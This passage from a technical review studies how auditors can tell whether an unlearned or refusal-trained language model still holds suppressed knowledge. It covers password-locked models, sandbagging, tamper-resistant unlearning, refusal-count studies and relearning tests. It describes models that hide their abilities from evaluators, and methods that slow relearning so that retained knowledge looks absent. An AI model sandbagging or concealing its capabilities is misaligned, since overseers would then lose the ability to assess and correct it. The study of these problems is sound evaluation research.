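Some developers try to make relearning slow. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a well-known method for this, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a suppressed model and repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning it for 64 steps. After each simulation, TAR adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain about the forget domain. It uses a second loss to preserve the model's other capabilities.

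Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR model against 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. An untreated Llama model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. RMU reduced this to 31.2%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 64.9% on average. The TAR model scored 28.1% before fine-tuning and only 35.2% after it. An evaluator might conclude from these scores that the TAR model had never learned the subject, although it was made from the same Llama model that had scored 70.5%. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

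An early version of the training objective shows how a developer can shape a relearning curve without removing knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss during the simulated attack, the model's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then stayed low, so the attacker was held back only briefly. The model resisted throughout the simulated attack only after they changed the objective to reward uncertainty. A short relearning test could miss the difference between brief and lasting resistance.

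TAR held up less well when other researchers varied the fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had already noticed weaknesses against some learning rates and some forms of fine-tuning that use less compute. At the lowest learning rate Rosati and colleagues tried, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps, while the RMU model had reached 56%. At higher rates, the TAR model passed 60% in as few as 66 steps. This was about three times as many as the RMU model needed, so TAR did slow relearning, but by much less than the results at the lowest rate suggested. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR as a comparison because it was delicate and took a lot of compute, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

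In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, also found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful.

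One defence did hold in the test by Zloczower and colleagues. A Zephyr model treated with a method called VAA never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness. It had also lost a lot of general ability before the attack began: its accuracy was 42.5%, against 66.4% for the undefended version. The defence may have destroyed the capability or only made it hard to reach, and the low harmfulness scores are consistent with either. Zloczower and colleagues also note that a longer attack might have worked.

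### Slow fine-tuning with the knowledge intact

Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest proof that a model can resist fine-tuning without losing any knowledge. Their method, SpecDef, changes how the weights represent a computation without changing its result.

A small example shows why this can slow training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights are 1. Changing them to 1,000 and 0.001 leaves every output the same. But a small change to the second weight now has 1,000 times the effect on the output, and the loss curves a million times more steeply in that direction. Plain gradient descent then needs a learning rate about a million times smaller to remain stable. If the rest of the network uses the same learning rate, a weight that used to get halfway to its best value in seven steps would need about seven million.

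SpecDef makes a similar change inside a few layers of a language model and adds layers that cancel it out. Rosati and colleagues found that scores on standard tests changed by no more than one point. When they fine-tuned Llama on the forget domain with a strong enough version of the change in place, the model collapsed before reaching the target score at every learning rate they tried. They count this collapse as a successful defence, but it would be a failure for an elicitation diagnostic, because the model knew as much after the change as it did before.

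The SpecDef paper also proves a limit on this kind of protection. Somebody who recognises what the developer has done can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the compute required rises in proportion to the added size. An evaluator could do the same, or could notice the unusual weights, which SpecDef is not designed to hide. The proof covers methods that use the weights to control how fast training converges. It does not establish whether a model that still learns slowly has any knowledge to recover.

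Slow learning can also have less deliberate causes. When O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their filtered models' training, the models seemed slightly slower to learn the true material during fine-tuning. The effect was too weak to serve as a defence, but it is another case in which relearning speed changed for reasons other than how many true facts the developer had removed.

### What can still be inferred from speed

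Fast recovery remains good evidence of stored knowledge if a matched never-learned model recovers slowly. The two models need the same architecture and retain-domain training, and each should use its own best learning rate. A general head start, such as knowing neighbouring biology or quickly learning the answer format, would then help both. Filter leakage is a lesser concern because it would make the never-learned model relearn faster, which would narrow the gap and make the test more conservative.

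However, the never-learned control must not be a model whose relearning has been slowed. If an evaluator used the largest DETER model as the control, the plain filtered model would have savings of about 0.95. The diagnostic would then indicate hidden medical knowledge in the filtered model, even though its developers had removed nearly every medical document from its training data.

Slow relearning is much weaker evidence than fast relearning, because missing knowledge is only one of its causes. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model's medical knowledge was suppressed or never learned. If 90% of suppressed models relearn quickly and only 5% of never-learned models do, fast relearning raises the probability of suppression from 50% to about 95%, and slow relearning lowers it to about 10%. Now suppose developers adopt suppression methods that resist fine-tuning, so that only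 45% of suppressed models relearn quickly. Fast relearning still raises the probability to 90%, but slow relearning lowers it only to about 37%, so the evaluator can no longer be confident that the knowledge is missing.

Researchers can partly distinguish damage from missing knowledge by applying the same suppression method to a filtered model and an unfiltered one, then comparing how fast the two relearn. Damage from the method should slow both, so faster relearning by the unfiltered model would suggest that its knowledge survived. Glarou and Jaggi came close to this test with 113-million-parameter models. When suppression reduced general performance by similar amounts, it slowed relearning substantially more in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, as expected if the unfiltered models had kept medical knowledge. An outside evaluator can rarely make this comparison for a released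 model, because it requires pretraining a filtered copy and knowing exactly how the developer suppressed the original.

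## Models trained to refuse or to hide a capability they keep

Nobody can measure exactly how much biology knowledge survives in an unlearned model, which makes the model an uncertain positive control. Other kinds of suppression leave a capability that researchers can check directly. They can compare a model that refuses with the same model before its refusal training, or build a model that answers well only when the prompt contains a password.

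### Refusal training

A refusal gets no credit on a test, so refusal training can lower a model's score without removing knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested OLMo-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from several stages of training, on questions about culture. With each stage of post-training, the model refused more often, but the answers it gave became more accurate. This suggests that the training blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. However, accuracy could also have risen because the model declined questions it would have got wrong. Ruling that out would require comparing earlier and later checkpoints' answers to the same questions.

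Researchers noticed early on that a little fine-tuning can undo refusals. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites four papers from 2023 in which fine-tuning on very few examples removed safety training. The paper adds that it isn't always clear whether such fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability or restores one the model had lost.

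Later work shows that a small amount of training data can change when a model refuses. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) retrained a model that refused too readily, using data that included only ten harmless prompts of the kind it wrongly refused and 210 ordinary ones. The retrained model answered about 90% of harmless prompts on tests of excessive refusal and scored 99% on a safety test with harmful prompts. Using 50 wrongly refused prompts instead of ten raised the share of harmless prompts it answered by less than a percentage point.

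Fine-tuning can also change refusals as a side effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals before and after fine-tuning meant only to change a model's tone. On 14,000 medical prompts, Llama-70B refused 633 times before the fine-tuning, 50 times after training for a warm tone, and 710 times after training for a cold one. On trivia questions, Mistral-small's refusals rose from 14 to 147 after warm training. The counts come from matching phrases such as "I am unable", so they include refusals unrelated to safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that a model with 3 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that looked harmless.

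If an elicitation diagnostic counted refusals as wrong answers, warm training could have added up to 4 percentage points to Llama's medical score without adding or uncovering any medical knowledge. It's safer to count refusals separately.

Released chat models are poor calibration cases for refusal training because their developers seldom disclose how they trained them to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) mainly uses base models (models before post-training) for this reason. It also finds that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a released chat model, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so researchers can't assume that a released chat model has much suppression to remove.

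In a better test case, researchers would measure an ability in a base model and then train the model to refuse to use it. The never-learned counterpart would be a filtered model given the same refusal training. Rathi and Radford's filtered and unfiltered chat models would make such a pair.

### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually just adds a *wrapper* over a capability that stays intact. By their definition, a network has a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer, even when its final output is wrong.

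They tested the idea by pretraining a small network on several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a* appears in a string, and then fine-tuning it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

When pretraining had included very little counting of *b*, the network learned this shortcut. It did badly on strings without the pattern and quickly lost accuracy at its old task of counting *a*. After gentle fine-tuning, though, deleting the wrapper, which was just 5 to 15 neurons, restored the old ability, and a linear classifier could still recover the number of *a*s from the network's activations.

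Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a network's weights, so they knew exactly how the network counted before fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned it to count *b*, it usually still attended to *a*. Its attention changed only when they used a larger learning rate and data without the shortcut. Gentle fine-tuning therefore commonly produces wrappers, but heavier fine-tuning can alter the underlying computation.

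Their next test, *reverse fine-tuning*, is a relearning experiment with a never-learned control. They trained the fine-tuned networks to count *a* again and compared them with a network that had only ever learned to count *b*. The control needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. Networks that had practised both letters often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, for savings of at least 0.78. The network that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, for savings of about 0.33.

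Deleting a few neurons had shown that the model still had the ability to count *a*, yet relearning was only a third faster than learning from scratch. Low savings can therefore understate what a model has kept, even when nobody has tried to make relearning slow.

Jain and colleagues also pretrained language models on simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. The never-learned control had no stories with twists in its pretraining data. Most of the fine-tuned models still put a twist in 31% to 69% of their stories, so they began retraining at a higher rate than the control. Only one of the three procedures brought the rate down to the control's 12%. The table gives the share of stories with a twist as these models were retrained to write twists.

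| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both suppressed models improved faster than the control at first. The one with the lower learning rate reached 81% by 300 steps, while the control took until 3,000. But the other suppressed model never reached 81%, so if that were the target, the control would look more like a model with hidden knowledge than it would. The rates are also imprecise. Almost all the percentages in the full comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from as few as 16 stories. The gap between 56% and 31% would then be nine stories against five.

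The loss curves are better evidence. In the suppressed models, loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the never-learned control did not reach.

### Password-locked models

In most relearning experiments, researchers infer that a capability survived because it came back. If a model is trained to show the capability only when given a password, they can use the password to check beforehand that the capability is still there. Fabien Roger described the idea in 2023, in *Password-locked models*, as a way to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying". Evaluators now say a model is *sandbagging* when it conceals its true ability in a test.

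Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to answer well when a password was in the prompt and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The password contains no information about the task, so any improvement it brings must come from the model. This gives two fixed points, the accuracy with the password and the accuracy without it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls the difference between them the gap. The success of an elicitation method is then the share of the gap that it closes:

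$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}}-A_{\text{locked}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $A_{\text{after}}$ is the accuracy without the password once the method has been at work. If a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and fine-tuning brings the first figure to 42%, recovery is 0.8.

Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks. In each, they fine-tuned the locked model on good answers without the password and then tested it on new problems.

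| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Good examples needed to recover most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

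A model can't learn competition maths from one good solution, so the gain from a single example is about as clear a case of elicitation as possible. This case also resembles Donoway and colleagues' toy model of choosing among known rules.

The exam probably needed more examples because each one contains little information. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a choice among four options and harder to memorise. An evaluator who stopped at, say, 20 examples on every task would find the hidden maths ability but miss much of the hidden exam knowledge.

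In the "one example" result, the model trained on the same solution hundreds of times, so relearning took very few examples but many more training steps. Greenblatt and colleagues also chose the stopping point with the best average test score, which makes the results look slightly better than an evaluator without the test answers could expect.

### Recovery without the missing information

Several of their other results are hard to explain if fine-tuning taught the model new skills. Fine-tuning on maths problems from one area, such as algebra, restored accuracy in the other areas about as well as fine-tuning on problems from all of them. A model locked on both coding and maths regained much of its ability in one after fine-tuning on examples of the other. This usually held even when coding and maths had different passwords.

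Examples from a subject that the lock had never covered were much less effective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found the same with locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For every locked model they built, one correct demonstration from a test on which the model was underperforming restored its full performance, though this sometimes also raised the scores of models with no hidden capabilities. Demonstrations from tests on which the model was already performing at full ability did not restore performance on the others. Training against refusals didn't help either, presumably because these models gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

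Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers slightly improved accuracy in two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than the ones the locked model was already giving, so it is unlikely to have learned anything from them. This improvement explains only a little of the recovery from good examples, but it could be the basis of a useful test, because a model that improves after training on bad answers probably had the capability already. The test would also need a control model that never learned the capability, in case training on bad answers helps with something trivial like the format.

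### When elicitation fails on a capability that is there

A positive control is most useful when an elicitation method fails to recover the hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions and trains on the correct ones. This requires a way to check answers but no good examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs, provided the weaker model that the locked model imitated was reasonably competent. It did worse on maths, where the weaker model, Pythia-1B, solved so few problems that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. It failed when they locked a model to produce random tokens.

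In all these cases the model could do the task with the password, so the failures to elicit it are definite false negatives, which a model that never learned the task could not provide. The failures also show that the result of elicitation depends on what the model does while locked. If the model scores very low, reinforcement learning has almost no successful attempts to reward, whether the model never learned the capability or is hiding it.

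The quality of the examples can limit recovery too. When the fine-tuning examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their accuracy with the password. When explaining bugs, they fell short of their performance with the password even after training on good reference answers, but came very close to it after training on examples from the model they had imitated during locking. Incomplete recovery can therefore be partly due to examples that don't suit the model.

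Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made a password lock harder to undo by combining it with circuit breaking, the method O'Brien and colleagues used to suppress biology knowledge. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (adding a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs) on ordinary password-locked models and on the circuit-broken ones.

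Prompting brought out the true ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's ability. Hofstätter and colleagues found some benefit in combining techniques, but they recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning whenever they can.

The prompting result contrasts with the one from Greenblatt and colleagues, whose locked models did no better when the prompt included worked examples. The researchers had trained their exam model to stay locked under such prompts, but the maths model stayed locked without that training. Password-locked models can therefore respond differently to the same method, so a method that works on one set needs testing on others.

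Later researchers have used the circuit-broken model as a hard case. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* includes a circuit-broken model among its five kinds of underperforming model and calls it the "robustness boundary". *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reuses both of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, with fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers as a strong baseline.

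The circuit-broken password-locked model shows that circuit breaking can disrupt a capability on most prompts while the same weights still support it on others. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, described earlier, had no password, so their training did not require them to keep the biology knowledge for any prompt, and they may have lost more of it.

### How good these models are as positive controls

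The label "capability present" is more certain for a password-locked model than for any unlearned one, but researchers still have to check that the lock works. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats accuracy with the password as the true ceiling because the password restored the original model's performance almost perfectly. With too little training, however, the model behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions. Taylor and colleagues required each of their underperforming models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant.

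The main weakness of these models is that their capabilities may be unusually easy to bring back. Locking trains the model to give good answers when the prompt contains the password, on the same task that the evaluator will test. In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt point out that a model hiding its ability for its own reasons might never have been trained on such answers and would have to work them out. They also think that future models could be easier to restore than locked ones, since more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. They consider locked models a poor imitation of accidental failures, in which nobody trained the model to underperform.

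The timing of the lock also affects how many examples a network needs to recover the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small networks that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some networks learned the functions first and got the lock in later fine-tuning, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same level. Among the networks locked later, more lock training also slowed recovery. All of these networks could apply the functions when given the password, so the differences in recovery came from how the researchers had hidden the ability.

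That range is modest, and even the slowest networks recovered with fairly few examples. But it means a threshold set on ordinary password-locked models, such as "recovers within ten examples", would be too strict for other hidden capabilities and could classify them as absent.

### The missing negative controls

Only Jain and colleagues ran the same relearning test on never-learned models as on suppressed ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had no matched model that lacked the ability. They used weaker Pythia models to set the accuracy that the locked models imitated, but they didn't put the weaker models through unlocking or measure their relearning curves.

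The Pythia models happen to provide a rough comparison. Before being used for locking, they were trained on good answers to a tenth of the problems so that they would at least attempt the tasks. Pythia-1B was still very bad at maths after training on about 1,250 problems, whereas the locked Deepseek model often recovered most of its maths after training on a good answer to just one. But Pythia-1B has about a seventh as many parameters as the Deepseek model and different pretraining, so it might have learned slowly for reasons unrelated to never having learned maths.

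*Password-locked models* shows what can go wrong without a control. Roger used reinforcement learning to get small models to write product reviews with high star ratings, and the locked models soon produced generic praise such as "excellent product". Models without a lock that had been trained only on reviews with three stars or fewer did the same. The task was so easy that improvement didn't show whether a model had been locked. The unlocked models also don't count as never-learned cases, since their pretraining text must have included plenty of praise.

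Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation techniques on models that all had the capability. Such a comparison can rank techniques by how much they recover, but it can't show whether a technique would also teach the task to a model that had never learned it. This is a small concern for prompting, because a few worked examples can't contain much of a subject. It is a bigger concern for fine-tuning, particularly on exams where a few hundred examples might teach a model the format and some of the content.

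Researchers could fill this gap with little compute by using the small function networks. When locked, a network skipped 16 of the 32 functions and passed the numbers through unchanged. Researchers could train a new network on only those incomplete answers, so that it behaved just like a locked network without its password but never learned the 16 functions. They could then fine-tune both networks on correct answers and count the examples each needs. If they left some of the 16 functions out of the fine-tuning data, the locked network might recover those too, while the new network would have no data from which to learn them.

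## Audits of unlearned models without a never-trained counterpart

Auditors of an unlearned language model usually have no never-learned version to compare it with. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain why this makes an ordinary relearning test hard to interpret. If the model regains its old accuracy after, say, 200 steps of fine-tuning, the auditors have no baseline for judging whether that is fast or slow. Deeb and Roger instead use test questions that the fine-tuning data can't teach the model to answer.

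### Testing on facts that cannot be guessed

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the dates of several hundred historical events. The auditor splits the events at random into five groups, fine-tunes the model on the dates in four of them, and tests it on the fifth. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. So if the fine-tuned model gets the dates in the fifth group right, they must already have been in its weights.

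Fine-tuning on other dates can help because the developer unlearned all five groups together. If unlearning made the model avoid giving these dates in general, training it to give some of them should undo the effect for the rest. Hinton and Plaut's network similarly regained pairs that were left out of retraining.

The auditor also no longer has to interpret the amount of fine-tuning, because no amount of training on the four groups would teach the model the missing dates. Training can therefore continue for as long as needed. The guessing rate replaces the never-learned model as the baseline.

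Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and unlearning had truly removed the date, the unlearned model's weights would not be predictably different. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning and $U$ for the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

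where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on the held-out facts means that this quantity is well above zero. Low accuracy doesn't prove that it is zero, since some other method might still extract the answer.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions grouped by subject, and 785 questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark that remained after aggressive filtering for overlap. Each test used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The measure was

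$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

Among unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other subjects, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every set of facts. The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so any benefit from learning the answer format should largely cancel out.

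Most of the knowledge had clearly survived, although the 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much came back because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

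Stronger unlearning made little difference. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and accuracy on the unlearned historical dates still rose sharply after fine-tuning. They also tested a model that other researchers had modified to resist fine-tuning. After a wide search over fine-tuning settings, it performed as well as the fine-tuned original model.

### Invented facts as controls

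With real facts, there is always some doubt about whether the model could have guessed the answers. Deeb and Roger therefore also generated random names and birth years, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965". These pairs could not have been in the pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Llama on them before applying unlearning.

Invented facts make a never-learned control easy to get, because the model from before fine-tuning on those facts can serve as one. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned this earlier model on four fifths of their invented birthdays, its best score on the rest was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They put the margin of error for such scores at up to 5.5 points, and picking the best of several runs raises the score, so the result probably reflects little or no real knowledge.

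The results for invented birthdays were very different from those for pretraining facts. Recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after GradDiff and after training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would produce. An auditor who had used only invented birthdays would have concluded that two of the three methods remove information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, in a way that unlearning can easily reverse. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often adds a thin wrapper. A well-known date also appears in many contexts during pretraining, whereas an invented birthday appears in a few similar sentences at the end of training. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one set of invented facts, and Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining.

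These tests can be sensitive to duplicates in the data. In the first version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning brought the unlearned birthdays back. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after GradDiff and wrong-answer training disappeared.

They also used invented birthdays to build a positive control. They trained only the first half of Llama's layers on the birthdays until the model scored 98%. Then they froze those layers, which kept the stored birthdays in place, and applied GradDiff to the second half. The model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's, which should make the hiding more specific to each fact. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

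The held-out test can therefore reverse GradDiff on invented birthdays when the model definitely still contains them. This makes it more likely that GradDiff erased many of the birthdays in the earlier experiment, where it could change every layer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because GradDiff may have hidden the facts differently in the two models.

### When held-out facts stay forgotten

The held-out test works only if training on one group of facts brings back another. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the network. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to produce something close to this separation.

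They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning adds one shared *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts, so fine-tuning on a few facts removes the inhibitor and brings back the rest. *Layered unlearning* is meant to create several inhibitors by working in stages. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, the developer first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Relearning B should then remove the later inhibitors but leave the first one, which covers only A.

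In a small model that classified points on a plane, ordinary unlearning cut accuracy on A to 2%, and relearning B raised it to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A only to 30%. Layered unlearning limited recovery in only one direction, since relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Qian and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern when they applied layered RMU to Zephyr-7B, a chat model.

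An auditor who fine-tuned the layered model on B and tested it on A might conclude that A was gone. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data raised scores by another 10 points on average in the difficult direction, so some of the knowledge that seemed missing was only harder to reach. Trying several splits and formats would be safer, but an auditor who doesn't know how the developer grouped the facts may never find the split that works.

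### Relearning from loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) restored forgotten content by fine-tuning unlearned models on small amounts of related text that didn't include the answers. They call this effect *benign relearning*.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then made it unlearn the same material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After they fine-tuned it again on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger". This method recovered missing names more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, but recovery became harder with more unlearning.

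They found the same effect on Li and colleagues' benchmark. An AI judge scored a model's answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on general background text without direct answers to the test questions raised it to 5.2.

To study the cause, Hu and colleagues trained Llama to memorise lists of common names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They made it unlearn the lists, then fine-tuned it on the part of each list up to "Anthony". The model started producing "Mark" again, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the new data. With seven copies of the pair in the original data, it produced the pair in 100% of tests after 17 steps, compared with 23% for three copies and zero for one. Unlearning had lowered the probability of both names but apparently hadn't removed the association between them.

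They also varied the fine-tuning text.

| Fine-tuning text | Tests in which the pair came back |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better, but the form of the text seems to matter too. The Japanese text did no better than gibberish even though it contained the key name, while the female names, which didn't contain it, did twice as well.

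### Topic or syntax

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that form explains most of the effect. They first reanalysed BLUR, a later benchmark by an overlapping group of researchers, in which text on a closer topic had restored more of the unlearned knowledge. The sets of related text were different sizes, so one pass through each gave the models different numbers of training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when the researchers measured it. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry.

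They then separated topic from form using TOFU, a standard collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama model learned all of them and then unlearned ten authors. They tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

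Yoon and colleagues measured the likeness between two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Average similarity to the test material was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set on the same topic. The table shows the share of forgotten names that came back. The last column is for a never-learned model, which Yoon and colleagues took from a version trained only on the other 190 authors.

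| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model, same topic | Unlearned model, same form | Never-learned model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column shows that the fine-tuning text did not give the names away. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so each is probably based on only about ten names, but a difference between eight names and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

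Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the standard wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and has less effect on the name that follows. To test this, they put that wording in the prompt, and the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. When they unlearned the same facts using varied paraphrases of the questions, this prompt eventually stopped working, and so did fine-tuning on questions of the same form. Unlearning with paraphrases may have removed the facts, or only hidden them in a way that these two methods can't undo.

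A test of knowledge from pretraining gave a similar result. After Llama-2-7b unlearned Harry Potter trivia, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned it on either passages about Harry or trivia about other fictional worlds, with questions such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" The passages had little effect on the model's scores, even though they gave full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. The trivia about other worlds, which contained none of the answers, sometimes raised the scores to their original level or higher.

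These experiments don't fully isolate syntax, because the questions with the same form also asked for the same kind of answer. The model practised naming authors as well as using certain phrases. A third set of questions that asked for authors' names in very different words would help separate the effect of syntax from that of answer type. Topic also matters, since only the text containing "Anthony" in an English context fully restored the pair in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

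The disagreement means that failing to recover knowledge by fine-tuning on text about the right topic is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. In the TOFU experiment, an auditor who fine-tuned only on other facts about the ten authors would have found nothing, although most of the names were still in the model.

### When the audit supplies new information

An audit can also appear to find knowledge that a model never had. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy improved significantly, even though it couldn't have known anything about the authors beforehand. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an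 unlearned model might have taken it as evidence of hidden knowledge.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. They say the questions are about distinct people, but there are ten questions per author, so a split by question could put the same author in both the training and test sets. If so, some of the gain would be ordinary learning. Either way, the auditor would have been wrong to call the gain elicitation.

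Yoon and colleagues' experiment also used TOFU, but their never-learned model recovered no names, probably because of the type of answer required. A model can do better on a four-option question by using patterns in what right answers tend to look like, but that won't help it write an invented author's full name. Facts that seem independent may therefore still be guessable in multiple-choice form. This is worth checking on a model that can't know them, as Deeb and Roger did with their birthday facts.

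In another experiment, Feng and colleagues tested how the format of the data affects relearning. They used two models that had unlearned biology from Li and colleagues' benchmark, one using multiple-choice questions and negative preference optimisation (NPO), the other using running text and RMU. They fine-tuned each model separately on each kind of data, which gave four relearned models. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. The two starting models differed in both method and format, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But an auditor who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning could easily choose the format that needs more examples and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

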